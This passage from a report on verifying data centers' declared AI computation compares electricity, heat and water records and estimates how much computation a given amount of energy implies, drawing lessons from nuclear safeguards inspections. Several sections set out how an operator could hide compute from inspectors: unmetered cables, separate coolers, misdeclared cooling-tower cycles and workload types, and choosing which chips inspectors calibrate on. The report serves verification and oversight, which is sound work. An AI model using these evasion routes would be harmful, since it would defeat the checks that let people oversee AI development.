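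In another chapter, Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, describes the physical work that followed. Staff opened tens of thousands of waste drums and measured the uranium in them. Inspectors also began checking non-nuclear materials. Making uranium metal, for instance, uses calcium or magnesium and leaves slag, so the slag has to match the metal the operator declares. Cleaning up and remeasuring took more than a decade. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries whose nuclear material had all remained in peaceful use.

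### Plutonium samples in North Korea

In North Korea, inspectors found a contradiction within months. North Korea submitted its first inventory on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a few grams as Perricos recalls, in a building it called a radiochemical laboratory. Inspectors found that the building was a plant larger than a standard reprocessing plant.

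IAEA inspectors in North Korea took waste samples and wiped surfaces to collect traces of material. The agency had only recently gained access to laboratories that could analyse such traces, through its investigation in Iraq. North Korea agreed to the sampling voluntarily and, according to the inspectors PNNL interviewed, did not know how much the samples could reveal.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes. Each batch of fuel therefore has its own mix of plutonium isotopes, and when a plant dissolves the fuel, the separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have the same mix. In North Korea the two did not match, so the IAEA concluded that some undeclared plutonium must exist, but it could not say whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

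Inspectors accepted an innocent explanation for South Africa's missing uranium, which may have weighed around 100 kg, because measurement error in poorly analysed tails could easily account for it. A few grams of plutonium would have been enough to disprove North Korea's declaration, since no plausible error in weighing or sampling would make plutonium from one batch of fuel look like plutonium from another.

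The inspectors had proved that North Korea's declared history was wrong, but their samples could not show how much the country had hidden. At a meeting in Vienna that winter, the IAEA asked to revisit a suspect site and take samples below ground. According to a later United Nations document, the agency concluded that it could not confirm that the inventory was correct or complete, and on 9 February 1993 it formally requested access to two locations. Perricos recalls showing the agency's governing board satellite images of a waste site that North Korea had since buried and planted with trees. North Korea did not grant access, and the inspectors could not establish the true history.

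### Electricity theft on a shared line

Electricity companies can look for theft with the kind of grid balance that Parshall describes, drawn up for a single feeder, a power line that supplies a group of customers and has its own meter where the energy enters:

unexplained energy = feeder reading − sum of customer readings − estimated losses.

Suppose 1,000 megawatt-hours enter a feeder in a month, the customers' meters total 920 and the company expects to lose 50. That leaves 30 unexplained. If the standard deviation of the balance is 20 megawatt-hours, mostly because the company knows little about the line, an alarm set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate would sound only above 33, so the company would do nothing. If better data on the line reduced the standard deviation to 5 megawatt-hours, the threshold would fall to about 8, and the same 30 would be far above it. The company could then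 detect a theft of 16 megawatt-hours 95 percent of the time, compared with 66 before.

Losses are hard to estimate because the heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the load on a line quadruples its losses. Two months with the same total consumption can therefore have different losses if customers used power steadily in one and all at once in the other. A company that assumes losses are a fixed percentage of consumption will suspect theft in the month with the peaks. Hourly readings help it avoid this mistake, but it also needs to know the resistance of the wires and which customers are connected to which line. If its records list a customer on the wrong line, the error can look exactly like theft on one line and a gain of energy on another.

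The balance identifies a suspicious line but doesn't show which customer is stealing. If one customer has altered a meter so that it records only half the true consumption, the unexplained energy will rise and fall with that meter's readings. Software can search for this pattern by testing how well each customer's hourly readings predict the unexplained energy. The test works poorly if many customers use power at the same times, and it fails against someone who runs a separate cable past the meter, because that consumption need not follow the meter's readings. A broken meter can produce the same pattern as an altered one, so the company still has to send someone to inspect it.

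### Independent measurements and specific declarations

The feeder meter is useful evidence because the customers suspected of theft do not control it. In North Korea, the state supplied the declaration but could not influence the laboratory analysis of the samples. The South African electricity record was not independent in this way, because even a copy from the national electricity company would have come from another arm of the same state. This is why the age of the ink mattered so much to inspectors who already had thousands of consistent records.

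A declaration also has to be specific before evidence can contradict it. North Korea declared particular fuel and a particular product, so inspectors could compare the isotopes in the two. South Africa declared how much uranium it had without explaining all its past uses, so its uranium balance could be correct while its bomb programme stayed secret. A data center operator who declares only "inference" for last spring gives an inspector almost nothing to compare with the electricity bill. If the operator also declared the models, the number of requests and the hours each group of chips worked, the inspector could estimate how much energy that work should have used and check it against the bill.

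## How closely can measurements of electricity, heat and water be made to agree?

Before comparing a data center's electricity bill with its declared work, an inspector has to know whether the bill covers all the electricity the site used. The best check is the amount of heat that left the building. With good instruments, the electricity and heat totals should agree to within a few percent. Water consumption can't be matched to electricity use nearly as closely.

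### The energy balance of a data center

For a data center, the energy balance over any period is

grid electricity + on-site generation = heat removed + increase in stored energy + exports.

Chips turn electricity into heat because every time a transistor switches, a small charge flows through the resistance of the circuit and warms it. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction turns that motion into heat. A little energy leaves in other forms, such as the light in optical cables. Each fibre carries only a few milliwatts, so ten thousand fibres would carry tens of watts out of a facility that draws 32 megawatts.

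An inspector should count a generator's output where its electricity enters the building's wiring and leave the engine outside the balance area, because the engine typically releases more than half of its fuel's energy as heat that never reaches the cooling plant. Some on-site generation is easy to overlook. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023) describes the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, which cools its computers with lake water. A small turbine driven by the water falling back to the lake cuts the pumps' power consumption by 30 percent.

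Exports are energy that leaves the site for someone else to use, such as battery power sold to the grid or hot water piped to a neighbour. *iDataCool* (2013) describes a supercomputer whose cooling water can reach 70 °C, hot enough to drive a machine that produces chilled water. If another building takes the heat, the inspector also needs readings from the pipe that carries it.

Suppose a facility draws 23,000 megawatt-hours from the grid in a month and generates another 400. Its cooling plant removes 22,000 megawatt-hours of heat, and an estimated 900 escape through ventilation, walls and outdoor transformers. A neighbour takes 300 as hot water, and the batteries end the month holding 5 more than they held at the start. The residual is

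23,400 − (22,000 + 900 + 300 + 5) = 195 megawatt-hours,

or 0.8 percent of the energy that entered. The weakest figure is the 900, because nobody measured it. An error of a fifth in that estimate would account for almost the whole residual.

Stored energy affects an hourly energy balance much more than a monthly one. A cooling system with 1,000 cubic metres of water stores 5.8 megawatt-hours when the water warms by 5 °C. Batteries that can supply 32 megawatts for ten minutes store another 5.3. Together they could cause an error of a third in an hourly balance, so hourly balances also require records of battery charge and water temperature. Over a month, the same 11 megawatt-hours are only 0.05 percent of the total. A battery that could run the site for four hours would store 128 megawatt-hours, or about 0.5 percent of a month's energy, and its charge would need to be recorded even for a monthly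 balance.

### Electricity meters

Electricity is the easiest of the three to measure accurately. The current and voltage at a large site's grid connection are too high for a meter to measure directly, so instrument transformers scale them down first, which adds their errors to the meter's own. A Class 0.2 meter, which utilities use to bill large customers, should be accurate to within 0.2 percent under normal conditions, and a Class 0.3 transformer to within 0.3 percent near full load. If the meter and both transformers err in the same direction, the reading could be off by up to 0.8 percent. If their errors are independent, about 0.5 percent is more realistic. The limit for a Class 0.3 current transformer doubles to 0.6 percent at a tenth of its rated current, so readings are less certain at a site running far below capacity.

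Meters further inside the building are usually less accurate. *BCA-IMDA Green Mark for New Data Centres* (2019), which sets the criteria for a Singapore government certificate, requires electricity meters of Class 1 (an error of about 1 percent) or better. The operator must measure both the whole facility's energy and the energy that leaves the distribution units for the computers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia documentation that suggests an error of 5 percent in the power Nvidia's chips report.

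NABERS, an Australian scheme that rates the energy efficiency of buildings, lets an assessor accept a group of sub-meters in a data center if their readings over at least seven days add up to within 5 percent of the upstream meter's reading (*The Rules*, 2024). The assessor also needs a wiring diagram showing that everything downstream of the main meter has a sub-meter and that no sub-meter takes power from anywhere else. The rules forbid virtual meters, whose readings software calculates from other data. This makes sense because a reading obtained by subtracting the other sub-meters from the main meter would always make the totals match exactly.

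If the totals differ by more than 5 percent, NABERS recommends checking the diagram first, then whether the software has matched each data stream to the right meter, and finally looking for faulty meters on site. An inspector enforcing an AI agreement could follow the same order, since wrong labels are far more common than secret cables. But the inspector would need a tighter tolerance, because NABERS rates efficiency and isn't designed to detect hidden machine halls. At a 32-megawatt facility, 5 percent is 1.6 megawatts, enough for more than a thousand H100s and their servers. Sub-meters with independent errors of 1 percent should agree with the main meter much more closely than that.

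Some electricity also turns into heat between the main meter and the meters at the racks, which makes their readings harder to compare. BCA and IMDA award points to data centers whose transformers, batteries and distribution units deliver at least 85 percent of the incoming power to the computers, so even a site that earns them may lose 15 percent. An operator could exaggerate these losses to cover a hidden load. Comparing electricity with heat avoids this problem for equipment inside the building, because heat from a transformer reaches the cooling system just as heat from a chip does.

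### Why small temperature errors matter

To measure heat, an engineer multiplies how much coolant flows by how much it warms:

heat per second = flow × density × specific heat × temperature difference.

For water, density is about 1 kilogram per litre and specific heat is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Carrying 32 megawatts away in water that warms by 10 °C therefore takes

32,000 ÷ (1 × 4.19 × 10) = 764 litres a second.

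If the water warms by 10 °C and one of the two temperature sensors reads 0.1 °C too high, the calculated heat is wrong by 1 percent, or 320 kilowatts. If the water warms by only 5 °C, the pumps have to move twice as much of it to carry the same heat, and the same sensor error becomes 2 percent, or 640 kilowatts. Over a year, that would add 5.6 gigawatt-hours to the calculated total or remove as much from it.

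Temperature differences this small are normal in cooling plants. AHRI (2023), an American trade association for makers of cooling equipment, rates chillers with water entering at 12 °C and leaving at 7 °C, but its standard allows designs with differences from 2.8 to 11.1 °C. At 2.8 °C, a sensor error of 0.1 °C causes a 3.6 percent error in the measured difference. The difference also shrinks when the computers are less busy, unless the pumps slow down. At constant flow, a loop designed for a difference of 10 °C at full load has a difference of 2.5 °C at quarter load, and the same sensor error rises from 1 to 4 percent.

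Two temperature sensors that both read 0.1 °C too high cause no error in the difference between them, so manufacturers of heat meters sell sensors in matched pairs. The error is largest when one sensor reads too high and the other too low. For laboratory tests of chillers, ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, requires each sensor to be accurate to 0.11 °C and flow measurements to 1 percent. With a temperature difference of 5 °C, sensors at opposite ends of that range would give an error of 4.4 percent, before any error in the flow. BCA and IMDA ask for flow meters with the same 1 percent accuracy but temperature sensors accurate to 0.05 °C, which reduces the largest error from the sensors to 2 percent.

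Ordinary commercial heat meters are less accurate. The European standard, EN 1434, allows a typical Class 2 meter to be wrong by a little over 4 percent when the water warms by 10 °C and by more than 5 percent when it warms by 5 °C. Many meters are more accurate than the standard requires.

The other terms in the formula can also introduce errors. A litre of water at 45 °C weighs about 1 percent less than a litre at 7 °C, so assuming exactly 1 kilogram per litre overstates the heat from a warm-water system by that much. Many loops also contain antifreeze, and water mixed with 30 percent ethylene glycol carries roughly 8 percent less heat per litre for the same temperature rise. Sampling the coolant is worthwhile because an inspector who assumed pure water would find a large excess of heat at an honest site.

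Heat that leaves in air is much harder to measure. A cubic metre of air carries only about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, compared with nearly 4,200 for water. Air speed and temperature also vary across a duct, so a single sensor may not represent the average. Where liquid cools the chips but air cools everything else in the server, the inspector can accurately measure the heat carried by the liquid, but usually has to measure the rest where the air transfers its heat to another water loop.

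### How well real plants balance

Singapore requires the owners of many buildings to show that their cooling plants' instruments agree. BCA's *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) sets out the test for a water-cooled chiller. A chiller takes heat from the building's chilled water and pumps it into a second stream, called condenser water, which goes to the cooling tower. The electricity that drives its compressor ends up in the condenser water too:

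heat rejected = heat taken from the building + compressor power.

The code gives made-up readings as an example. In the first minute, 84.1 litres a second of chilled water cool from 12.6 to 6.7 °C, giving up 2,079 kilowatts of heat. The compressor draws 308 kilowatts. The condenser water should therefore carry off 2,387 kilowatts, but the figure calculated from its flow and temperatures is 2,496, a discrepancy of 4.4 percent. An error of 0.27 °C in the condenser water's temperature difference would explain it.

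The 22 readings in the example range from −6.8 to +4.6 percent. The plant passes because the test requires only 80 percent of a week's readings to fall within ±5 percent, and 18 of the 22 do. Over all 22 minutes combined, the discrepancy is 1.6 percent, much smaller than most of the single readings. Besides measurement error, minute-by-minute readings are affected by heat still travelling through the pipes, an effect that averages out over longer periods.

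Where pumps add significant heat to the water, the code corrects for it. If a pump's motor draws 30 kilowatts, the motor is 90 percent efficient and the pump is 80 percent efficient, the pump adds 30 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 5.4 kilowatts of heat. Auditors must also compare the plant's temperature sensors with a calibrated portable one, and the average difference may not exceed 0.07 °C.

BCA lists data centers among the exceptions to this code, but the 2019 Green Mark criteria applied a similar test to new data centers that sought the certificate. To pass, more than 80 percent of the readings over one week had to be within 5 percent. SGBC's *BCA and IMDA launch Green Mark for Data Centre 2024 criteria* (2024) reports that the two agencies have since significantly updated those criteria.

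Passing such a test is weaker evidence for an inspector than it may seem. A plant whose heat readings were 4 percent too low all year could pass, and at a facility that uses 280 gigawatt-hours a year, 4 percent is 11 gigawatt-hours. ASHRAE describes the energy balance in its chiller tests as a check for "gross errors". The test also can't reveal hidden computers, because heat from undeclared chips enters the chiller in the chilled water and leaves in the condenser water, so the chiller's balance closes whether or not anyone declared the chips. A good result shows that the heat meters work, but the inspector still has to compare their total with the electricity records.

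*From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) directly compares electricity and heat at a supercomputer well suited to the comparison. Water cooled every component, including the power supplies and network switches, so the racks needed no fans, and their insulation let almost no heat escape into the room. Even so, the water carried away only about 90 percent of the electrical power.

The gap did not grow when warmer water entered the machine. If the racks had been leaking heat through their sides, they should have leaked more when hotter, so the result suggests that the insulation worked. This makes the missing 10 percent harder to explain. Some of the heat may have escaped by another route, or the power and flow meters may have disagreed by several percent.

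An operator can hide a load in a steady gap like this. Suppose the heat in the water normally equals 90 percent of the metered electricity, and the operator adds 5 percent more power through a cable with no meter. The heat rises to 94.5 percent of the metered electricity. An inspector who expected a figure close to 100 percent would find this unremarkable, and might even think the records had improved. The inspector can detect the change only with a baseline from a period when nothing was hidden, which would show that 90 percent was normal.

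### What expensive instruments can achieve

Operators of nuclear power plants have a strong financial reason to measure heat accurately. An American reactor's licence limits its heat output, which the operator calculates from the flow, pressure and temperature of the water entering the steam generators and the steam leaving them. When analysing certain accidents, operators used to assume that the true output could be 2 percent higher than the reading. NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) explains that a rule change in June 2000 let them assume a smaller error if they could justify it. An operator that bought a better flow meter could then apply to run its reactor at higher power.

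In *Davis Besse Heat Balance Uncertainty Calculation*, Boman (2007) calculated that with an ultrasonic flow meter accurate to 0.29 percent, the uncertainty in an Ohio nuclear reactor's heat output would be 0.369 percent, so the plant could seek a power increase of 1.63 percent. Almost all of the flow meter's error was systematic, so averaging more readings would not have helped. The steam temperature was uncertain by almost 0.9 °C. An error that large would ruin the measurement in a data center but does little harm in a reactor, because water absorbs far more heat when it boils than when it warms by 10 °C.

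Other plants later made similar gains. The NRC allowed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to raise the heat output of each of its two reactors from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts, an increase of about 1.66 percent. If a 32-megawatt data center could measure its heat as accurately as Davis-Besse, its uncertainty would be about 1 gigawatt-hour a year.

Even nuclear plants' instruments can be inaccurate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that water flow has been the least reliable reading over time, because the narrowed pipe sections that many plants use to measure it become fouled. Ultrasonic meters avoid that problem but have had others. In January 2004, the NRC approved an increase in the Fort Calhoun plant's power limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the manufacturer Westinghouse then warned the owner that the ultrasonic meter might be inaccurate,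 and in May the owner asked to return to the old limit before it had used the new one.

Fouling and drift are especially hard to account for when an inspector arrives months later. A flow meter that reads 2 percent low in January may have read correctly the previous May, or someone may have cleaned it in between. Calibration certificates from before and after the period would limit the possible error, if the operator had the meter tested that often.

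| Comparison | Published figure | What it tells an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-meters against a main meter, NABERS | Within 5 percent over at least a week | How much disagreement an energy-rating scheme accepts |
| Heat into and out of a chiller, BCA and IMDA | More than 80 percent of readings within 5 percent over a week | Whether the heat meters work |
| Heat in the water against electricity, *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* | About 90 percent | How large a gap can remain in a well-insulated machine |
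| Reactor heat output, Boman | Calculated uncertainty of 0.369 percent | What costly instruments can achieve |

A data center with good instruments should fall between these extremes. With the sensors that Singapore specifies and an electricity reading accurate to 0.5 percent, independent errors would combine to about 1.3 percent at a 10 °C temperature difference and about 1.8 percent at 5 °C. These figures assume that the meters cover all the heat, which is hard to achieve, as the supercomputer's missing 10 percent shows. An inspector should therefore expect a residual of a few percent at first, and could reduce it by tracing the unmeasured heat.

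### Water

The figure of about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for a cooling tower follows from the properties of water. Evaporating a kilogram at 30 °C takes about 2,430 kilojoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so

water evaporated per kilowatt-hour = 3,600 ÷ 2,430 = 1.48 litres.

This would be the whole calculation if towers lost water only by evaporation and removed heat in no other way. Neither is true.

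Towers also lose blowdown, which is the water that operators drain to keep minerals from building up. How much they drain depends on how concentrated they let the water become. If the minerals in the tower are C times as concentrated as in the fresh supply, engineers say that it runs at C cycles of concentration. Over time, the minerals that enter with the fresh water must equal those that leave in the blowdown, so the fresh water must be C times the blowdown. It must also equal evaporation plus blowdown. Together these give

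fresh water = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1).

A tower that evaporates 1.48 litres needs 2.22 litres of fresh water at three cycles of concentration and 1.73 litres at seven, a level for which BCA and IMDA award a point.

The tower also removes some heat by warming the air that passes through it, without evaporating water. This is called sensible cooling, and it is greatest in cold weather, when the incoming air is much colder than the water. If it removes a quarter of the heat, the tower evaporates a quarter less water. The fresh water needed per kilowatt-hour of heat then varies as follows.

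| | 3 cycles | 7 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| All heat leaves by evaporation | 2.2 litres | 1.7 litres |
| Three quarters leaves by evaporation | 1.7 litres | 1.3 litres |

If an inspector knows only that a site bought 2 million litres of water in a month, working backwards through this table shows that the water could have removed between 0.9 and 1.5 gigawatt-hours of heat. A separate meter on the drain would remove the uncertainty about cycles. Weather records and the tower's temperatures would help estimate the share of sensible cooling, but the result would still be far less exact than a measurement from a flow meter and two thermometers on the cooling loop.

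The operator can also exploit this uncertainty. If it ran the tower at seven cycles and declared three, it could remove 29 percent more heat with the same amount of purchased water. It would have to overstate the blowdown in its logs, much as a nuclear operator might overstate discarded waste to hide missing plutonium. Measuring the mineral concentration in the tower today would not show what it was last spring, though a continuous record from a conductivity sensor might.

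The water company's bill may not cover all the water a cooling tower uses. BCA and IMDA reward sites that supply their towers with rainwater or water that condenses on air-conditioning equipment. No outside company would record that water. Their criteria also require electricity meters but make a meter on the tower's water supply optional, worth half a point.

The water record at the supercomputing centre in Lugano would be almost useless as a measure of heat. The centre pumps 420 litres a second from the lake through its heat exchangers and then returns the water. If the flow stays the same, the centre uses as much water in a quiet month as in a busy one, and only the temperature of the returning water differs. At that flow, each degree Celsius of warming represents 1,760 kilowatts of heat.

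Dry coolers evaporate no water, so inspectors cannot use water consumption to check a data center that relies on them. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026) simulated cooling the chips directly with warm water. This eliminated on-site water use and reduced the ratio of the facility's total energy to its computers' energy from 1.43 to 1.25. Warm-water cooling needs no evaporation because the water leaves the chips hot enough for outdoor air to cool it, even in summer. Operators of new AI data centers have good reason to choose this design because it saves energy and water, so inspectors should not count on having a water record.

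Where cooling towers are in use, water records can still reveal a large falsification. If an operator halves the figures in its electricity and heat logs but leaves the water company's bill unchanged, no plausible combination of weather and blowdown will explain the mismatch. A cut of 10 percent would probably go unnoticed.

### Which false histories the physical records expose

It is more suspicious for the recorded heat to exceed the recorded electricity than the reverse, because there are few innocent explanations. Sunlight and humid outside air add some heat, and a meter may be wrong. When the recorded electricity exceeds the recorded heat, the gap is easier to explain because heat escapes by many routes that nobody measures.

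An omitted hall can produce either result, or neither, depending on how the operator supplies and cools it. The table assumes that the hall has no sub-meters and that all other records are genuine.

| Source of the hidden hall's power | Where its heat goes | Electricity against heat | Main meter against sub-meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main meter | Main cooling plant | Agree | Main meter too high |
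| Main meter | Separate cooler | Electricity too high | Main meter too high |
| Unmetered cable or generator | Main cooling plant | Heat too high | Agree |
| Unmetered cable or generator | Separate cooler | Agree | Agree |

A whole-building energy balance cannot detect an undeclared hall that shares the main meter and the main cooling plant, however accurate the instruments. The hall shows up only when someone compares the sub-meter total with the main meter, and only if the operator cannot explain away the difference as conversion losses or pumping. If a cable that bypasses the main meter feeds a declared hall, the hall's sub-meters record more energy than the main meter does. Only a search of the site would reveal a hall with its own power and cooling. Water measurements add little information, since water consumption follows the heat.

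Even if the electricity, heat and water measurements agreed perfectly, they would not reveal an operator who lied only about the type of computing work, because training and inference heat the coolant equally for the same energy use. To check the operator's claim, the inspector has to estimate how much computation the energy could have supported.

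## How much computation does a given amount of energy imply?

An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour delivered to it, depending on the workload. An inspector who converted a year's electricity into FLOP at one fixed rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 25. Ordinary training runs occupy a small part of that range, and an inspector who knows more about the declared work can narrow it further. But an operator with something to hide can choose where in the range its chips run.

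### What one operation costs

A chip stores numbers as patterns of ones and zeros, and it uses energy whenever a wire or transistor changes from one to the other. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for such circuits, which gives

energy per operation = share of the circuit that switches × capacitance per operation × voltage².

Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuit stores at a given voltage, and it grows with the amount of circuitry an operation uses.

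To find out how much these terms vary, they had an A100 multiply matrices (large grids of numbers), which is the main work an AI chip does in training and inference. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The lowest energy use was 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the highest was 19.5. The table shows how much each factor changed the energy per operation while the others stayed the same.

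| Factor | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit down to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where the chip keeps the numbers | 1.04 |
| Voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Number format matters most, because multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. In tests of a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) recorded about 46 watts for 8-bit arithmetic and 16.75 watts for 4-bit. The declared format may not be the one the chip computes in, since software can convert the numbers first. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a setting that makes a Blackwell chip do 32-bit matrix multiplications on its 16-bit circuits. For all but small matrices, this did about 40 percent more work per unit of energy.

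The values being multiplied affect energy use because multiplying by zero repeatedly flips few bits, while random numbers flip about half of them each time. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67 percent when they changed only the numbers in the matrices. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the chip also ran about 4 percent slower on the random numbers, so each operation took roughly 74 percent more energy. Later tests by Gregersen and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, found differences of almost 40 percent.

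Memory made little difference in the A100 measurements, but only because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. Fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from the small memory beside the arithmetic circuits. When a program uses each number only once or twice, the arithmetic circuits wait while the memory draws power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured this by training small language models with different batch sizes, the number of text passages the chip processes together. With 128 passages at a time, an A100 drew 307 watts and reached 28 percent of its peak speed. With one passage, it still drew 189 watts but reached only 0.4 percent, so each useful operation used roughly 40 times as much energy.

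Text generation often resembles the second case, because a model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time and the chip must read the model's internal numbers again for each one. This makes an inspector's job harder, because an operator hiding a training run will probably declare it as inference, the kind of work whose energy per operation is hardest to predict.

At a fixed voltage, changing the clock speed doesn't change the energy per operation, because doubling the clock doubles both the power and the number of operations per second. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage can move 10 percent either way, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

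Chips make these adjustments constantly and without instructions from the operator. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recorded an H100's clock moving between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz during a single steady multiplication, as the chip managed its own power and temperature. Meta reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that training speed for its largest Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because midday heat changed how the chips set their voltage and clock. Such small swings largely average out over a month, unlike a deliberate change of clock setting that lasts all month.

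### Differences between chips

Newer chips do more arithmetic per joule. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) compiles figures from Nvidia's specifications. They imply that, at peak speed, a 16-bit operation takes about 2 picojoules on the V100 of 2018, 1.3 on one version of the A100 and 0.5 on one version of the H100. An inspector therefore needs to know which chips a facility had during the declared period and how the operator divided the work among them. Moving declared work from V100s to H100s could free about three quarters of the energy it would otherwise need.

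Two chips of the same model also differ. *ClusterBench* (2026) attributes this to small variations in manufacturing, which change how much current leaks through a chip and how fast its clock can run. *PRISM* (2025) reports timings from more than 20,000 Nvidia chips in production clusters, in which the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by between 1.6 and 14 percent. Differences in energy may be larger or smaller than these differences in speed. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy directly on three more A100s and got results within 2 to 3 percent of each other, although three chips are too few to reveal rare outliers.

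The differences between chips persist over time. *GEM* (2026) compared chips at several batch sizes and found that the same ones were always the fastest and the slowest. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier work that found consistent differences between chips and very little variation within each chip. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) puts the variation within a single H100 or H200 at under 5 percent.

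Persistent differences between chips cause a systematic error in an inspector's estimate. Suppose the energy per operation varies across a facility's chips with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If the inspector calibrates on one chip, that chip's deviation from the average carries over to the estimate for the whole building. Testing 25 randomly chosen chips would reduce the error to about 1 percent. The inspector should choose them, because an operator could offer its least efficient chips to make it seem that the facility's energy was enough for fewer operations.

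### Energy that does no arithmetic

The model of a machine's power from the start of the report has a second term:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead.

Suppose a chip uses 1.2 picojoules per operation, performs 200 trillion operations a second and has 80 watts of overhead. One picojoule per operation at a trillion operations a second is one watt, so the chip draws 1.2 × 200 + 80 = 320 watts. A chip that uses 0.8 picojoules per operation and performs 300 trillion operations a second with the same overhead also draws 320 watts. The second chip does 50 percent more work in the same time, but a power meter would give the same reading for both.

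Overhead also varies. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested drew 62.9 watts when cold and idle, and up to 96.2 watts when idle just after heavy work. Fadel Argerich and colleagues cite measurements in which chips in live services used between 7 and 65 percent of their energy while idle, so an operator's claim that its inference ran inefficiently may well be true.

The rest of the server adds more overhead. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the power needs of AI clusters, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the other hardware, before counting cooling. But rated power is only a rough guide to actual use. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training, 18 percent below its rated 10.2 kilowatts. An inspector who took overhead from a data sheet could easily misjudge how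 much of the electricity reached the AI chips.

### The chips' own power readings

Most of the measurements above come from power sensors built into the chips. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested Nvidia's sensors on more than 70 chips and checked about 20 of them against an external meter. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 watts, but they found an error of roughly 5 percent, or 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts.

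The error comes mainly from a small resistor that the sensor uses to measure current. Its true resistance can differ slightly from its nominal value, so a given chip's readings are too high or too low by nearly the same percentage at every power level. The sensor is therefore reliable for comparing two jobs on one chip, but not for comparing two chips. Across thousands of chips the errors may mostly cancel, but Yang and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed. If a batch of resistors were all slightly off in the same direction, the building's total would be off too.

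The sensors also miss some of the chip's power use between readings. The A100's sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so it misses three quarters of the chip's running time. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading averages over a full second. When Yang and colleagues ran a test load on an A100 that switched between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30 percent. Spreading the measurements across different parts of the cycle reduced it to below 5 percent. *Kareus* (2026) reports that energy readings stabilize if the same job repeats for five seconds. Over a month, missed samples should therefore matter much less than the fixed percentage error, unless the changes in the chip's power use stay synchronized with the sensor.

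Good external meters are several times more accurate than the built-in sensors and do not rely on the operator's hardware. Those sensors are most useful to an inspector in the laboratory, for measuring how much energy a known job uses.

### The most hidden work a power meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from an inspector who has only a power meter and a declaration. They assume that the meter is trustworthy and has no error, and that the declared work really ran in the stated number format. The operator controls everything else, including the data, the clock and the idle state of the machine.

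The inspector raises an alarm only if the total energy exceeds what an honest operator could have used for the declared work. The calculation must therefore find how much energy a dishonest operator can save on the declared work, and how many hidden operations that energy could power.

At its peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second, one A100 could perform at most 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Suppose the operator truthfully declares 42 percent of that, or 4.72 × 10¹⁷. In the measurements, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data, so the declared work could have used as little as 519 kilojoules or as much as 1,033. The inspector does not know the actual figure and has to accept the higher one. An operator whose work used only 519 kilojoules would therefore have 514 to spare.

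Uncertainty about overhead leaves more energy for hidden work. With a 5 percent allowance for sensor error at each end of the measured range, the idle draw could be anywhere within a band 41.2 watts wide, which is 148 kilojoules over an hour. The operator can therefore use 514 + 148 = 662 kilojoules for hidden work without exceeding what an honest run might have used.

A hidden operation can be cheaper than any declared one, because the machine is already switched on and the operator pays only for the extra energy. To measure that extra cost, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work in windows of ten seconds, added more and more hidden work and recorded how fast the energy rose. The cheapest hidden operations, in 8-bit arithmetic, cost 0.53 picojoules. They use 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. So the energy limit is

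662 kilojoules ÷ 0.51 picojoules = 1.30 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time available. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes 42 percent of the hour, which leaves at most 58 percent. At 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the chip could perform at most 1.30 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, the same as the energy limit. The two limits coincide because 42 percent is the level of declared work that leaves the operator the most room for hidden work.

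The hidden-compute bound, β, expresses this as a share of what the chip could have done in the declared format in the whole hour:

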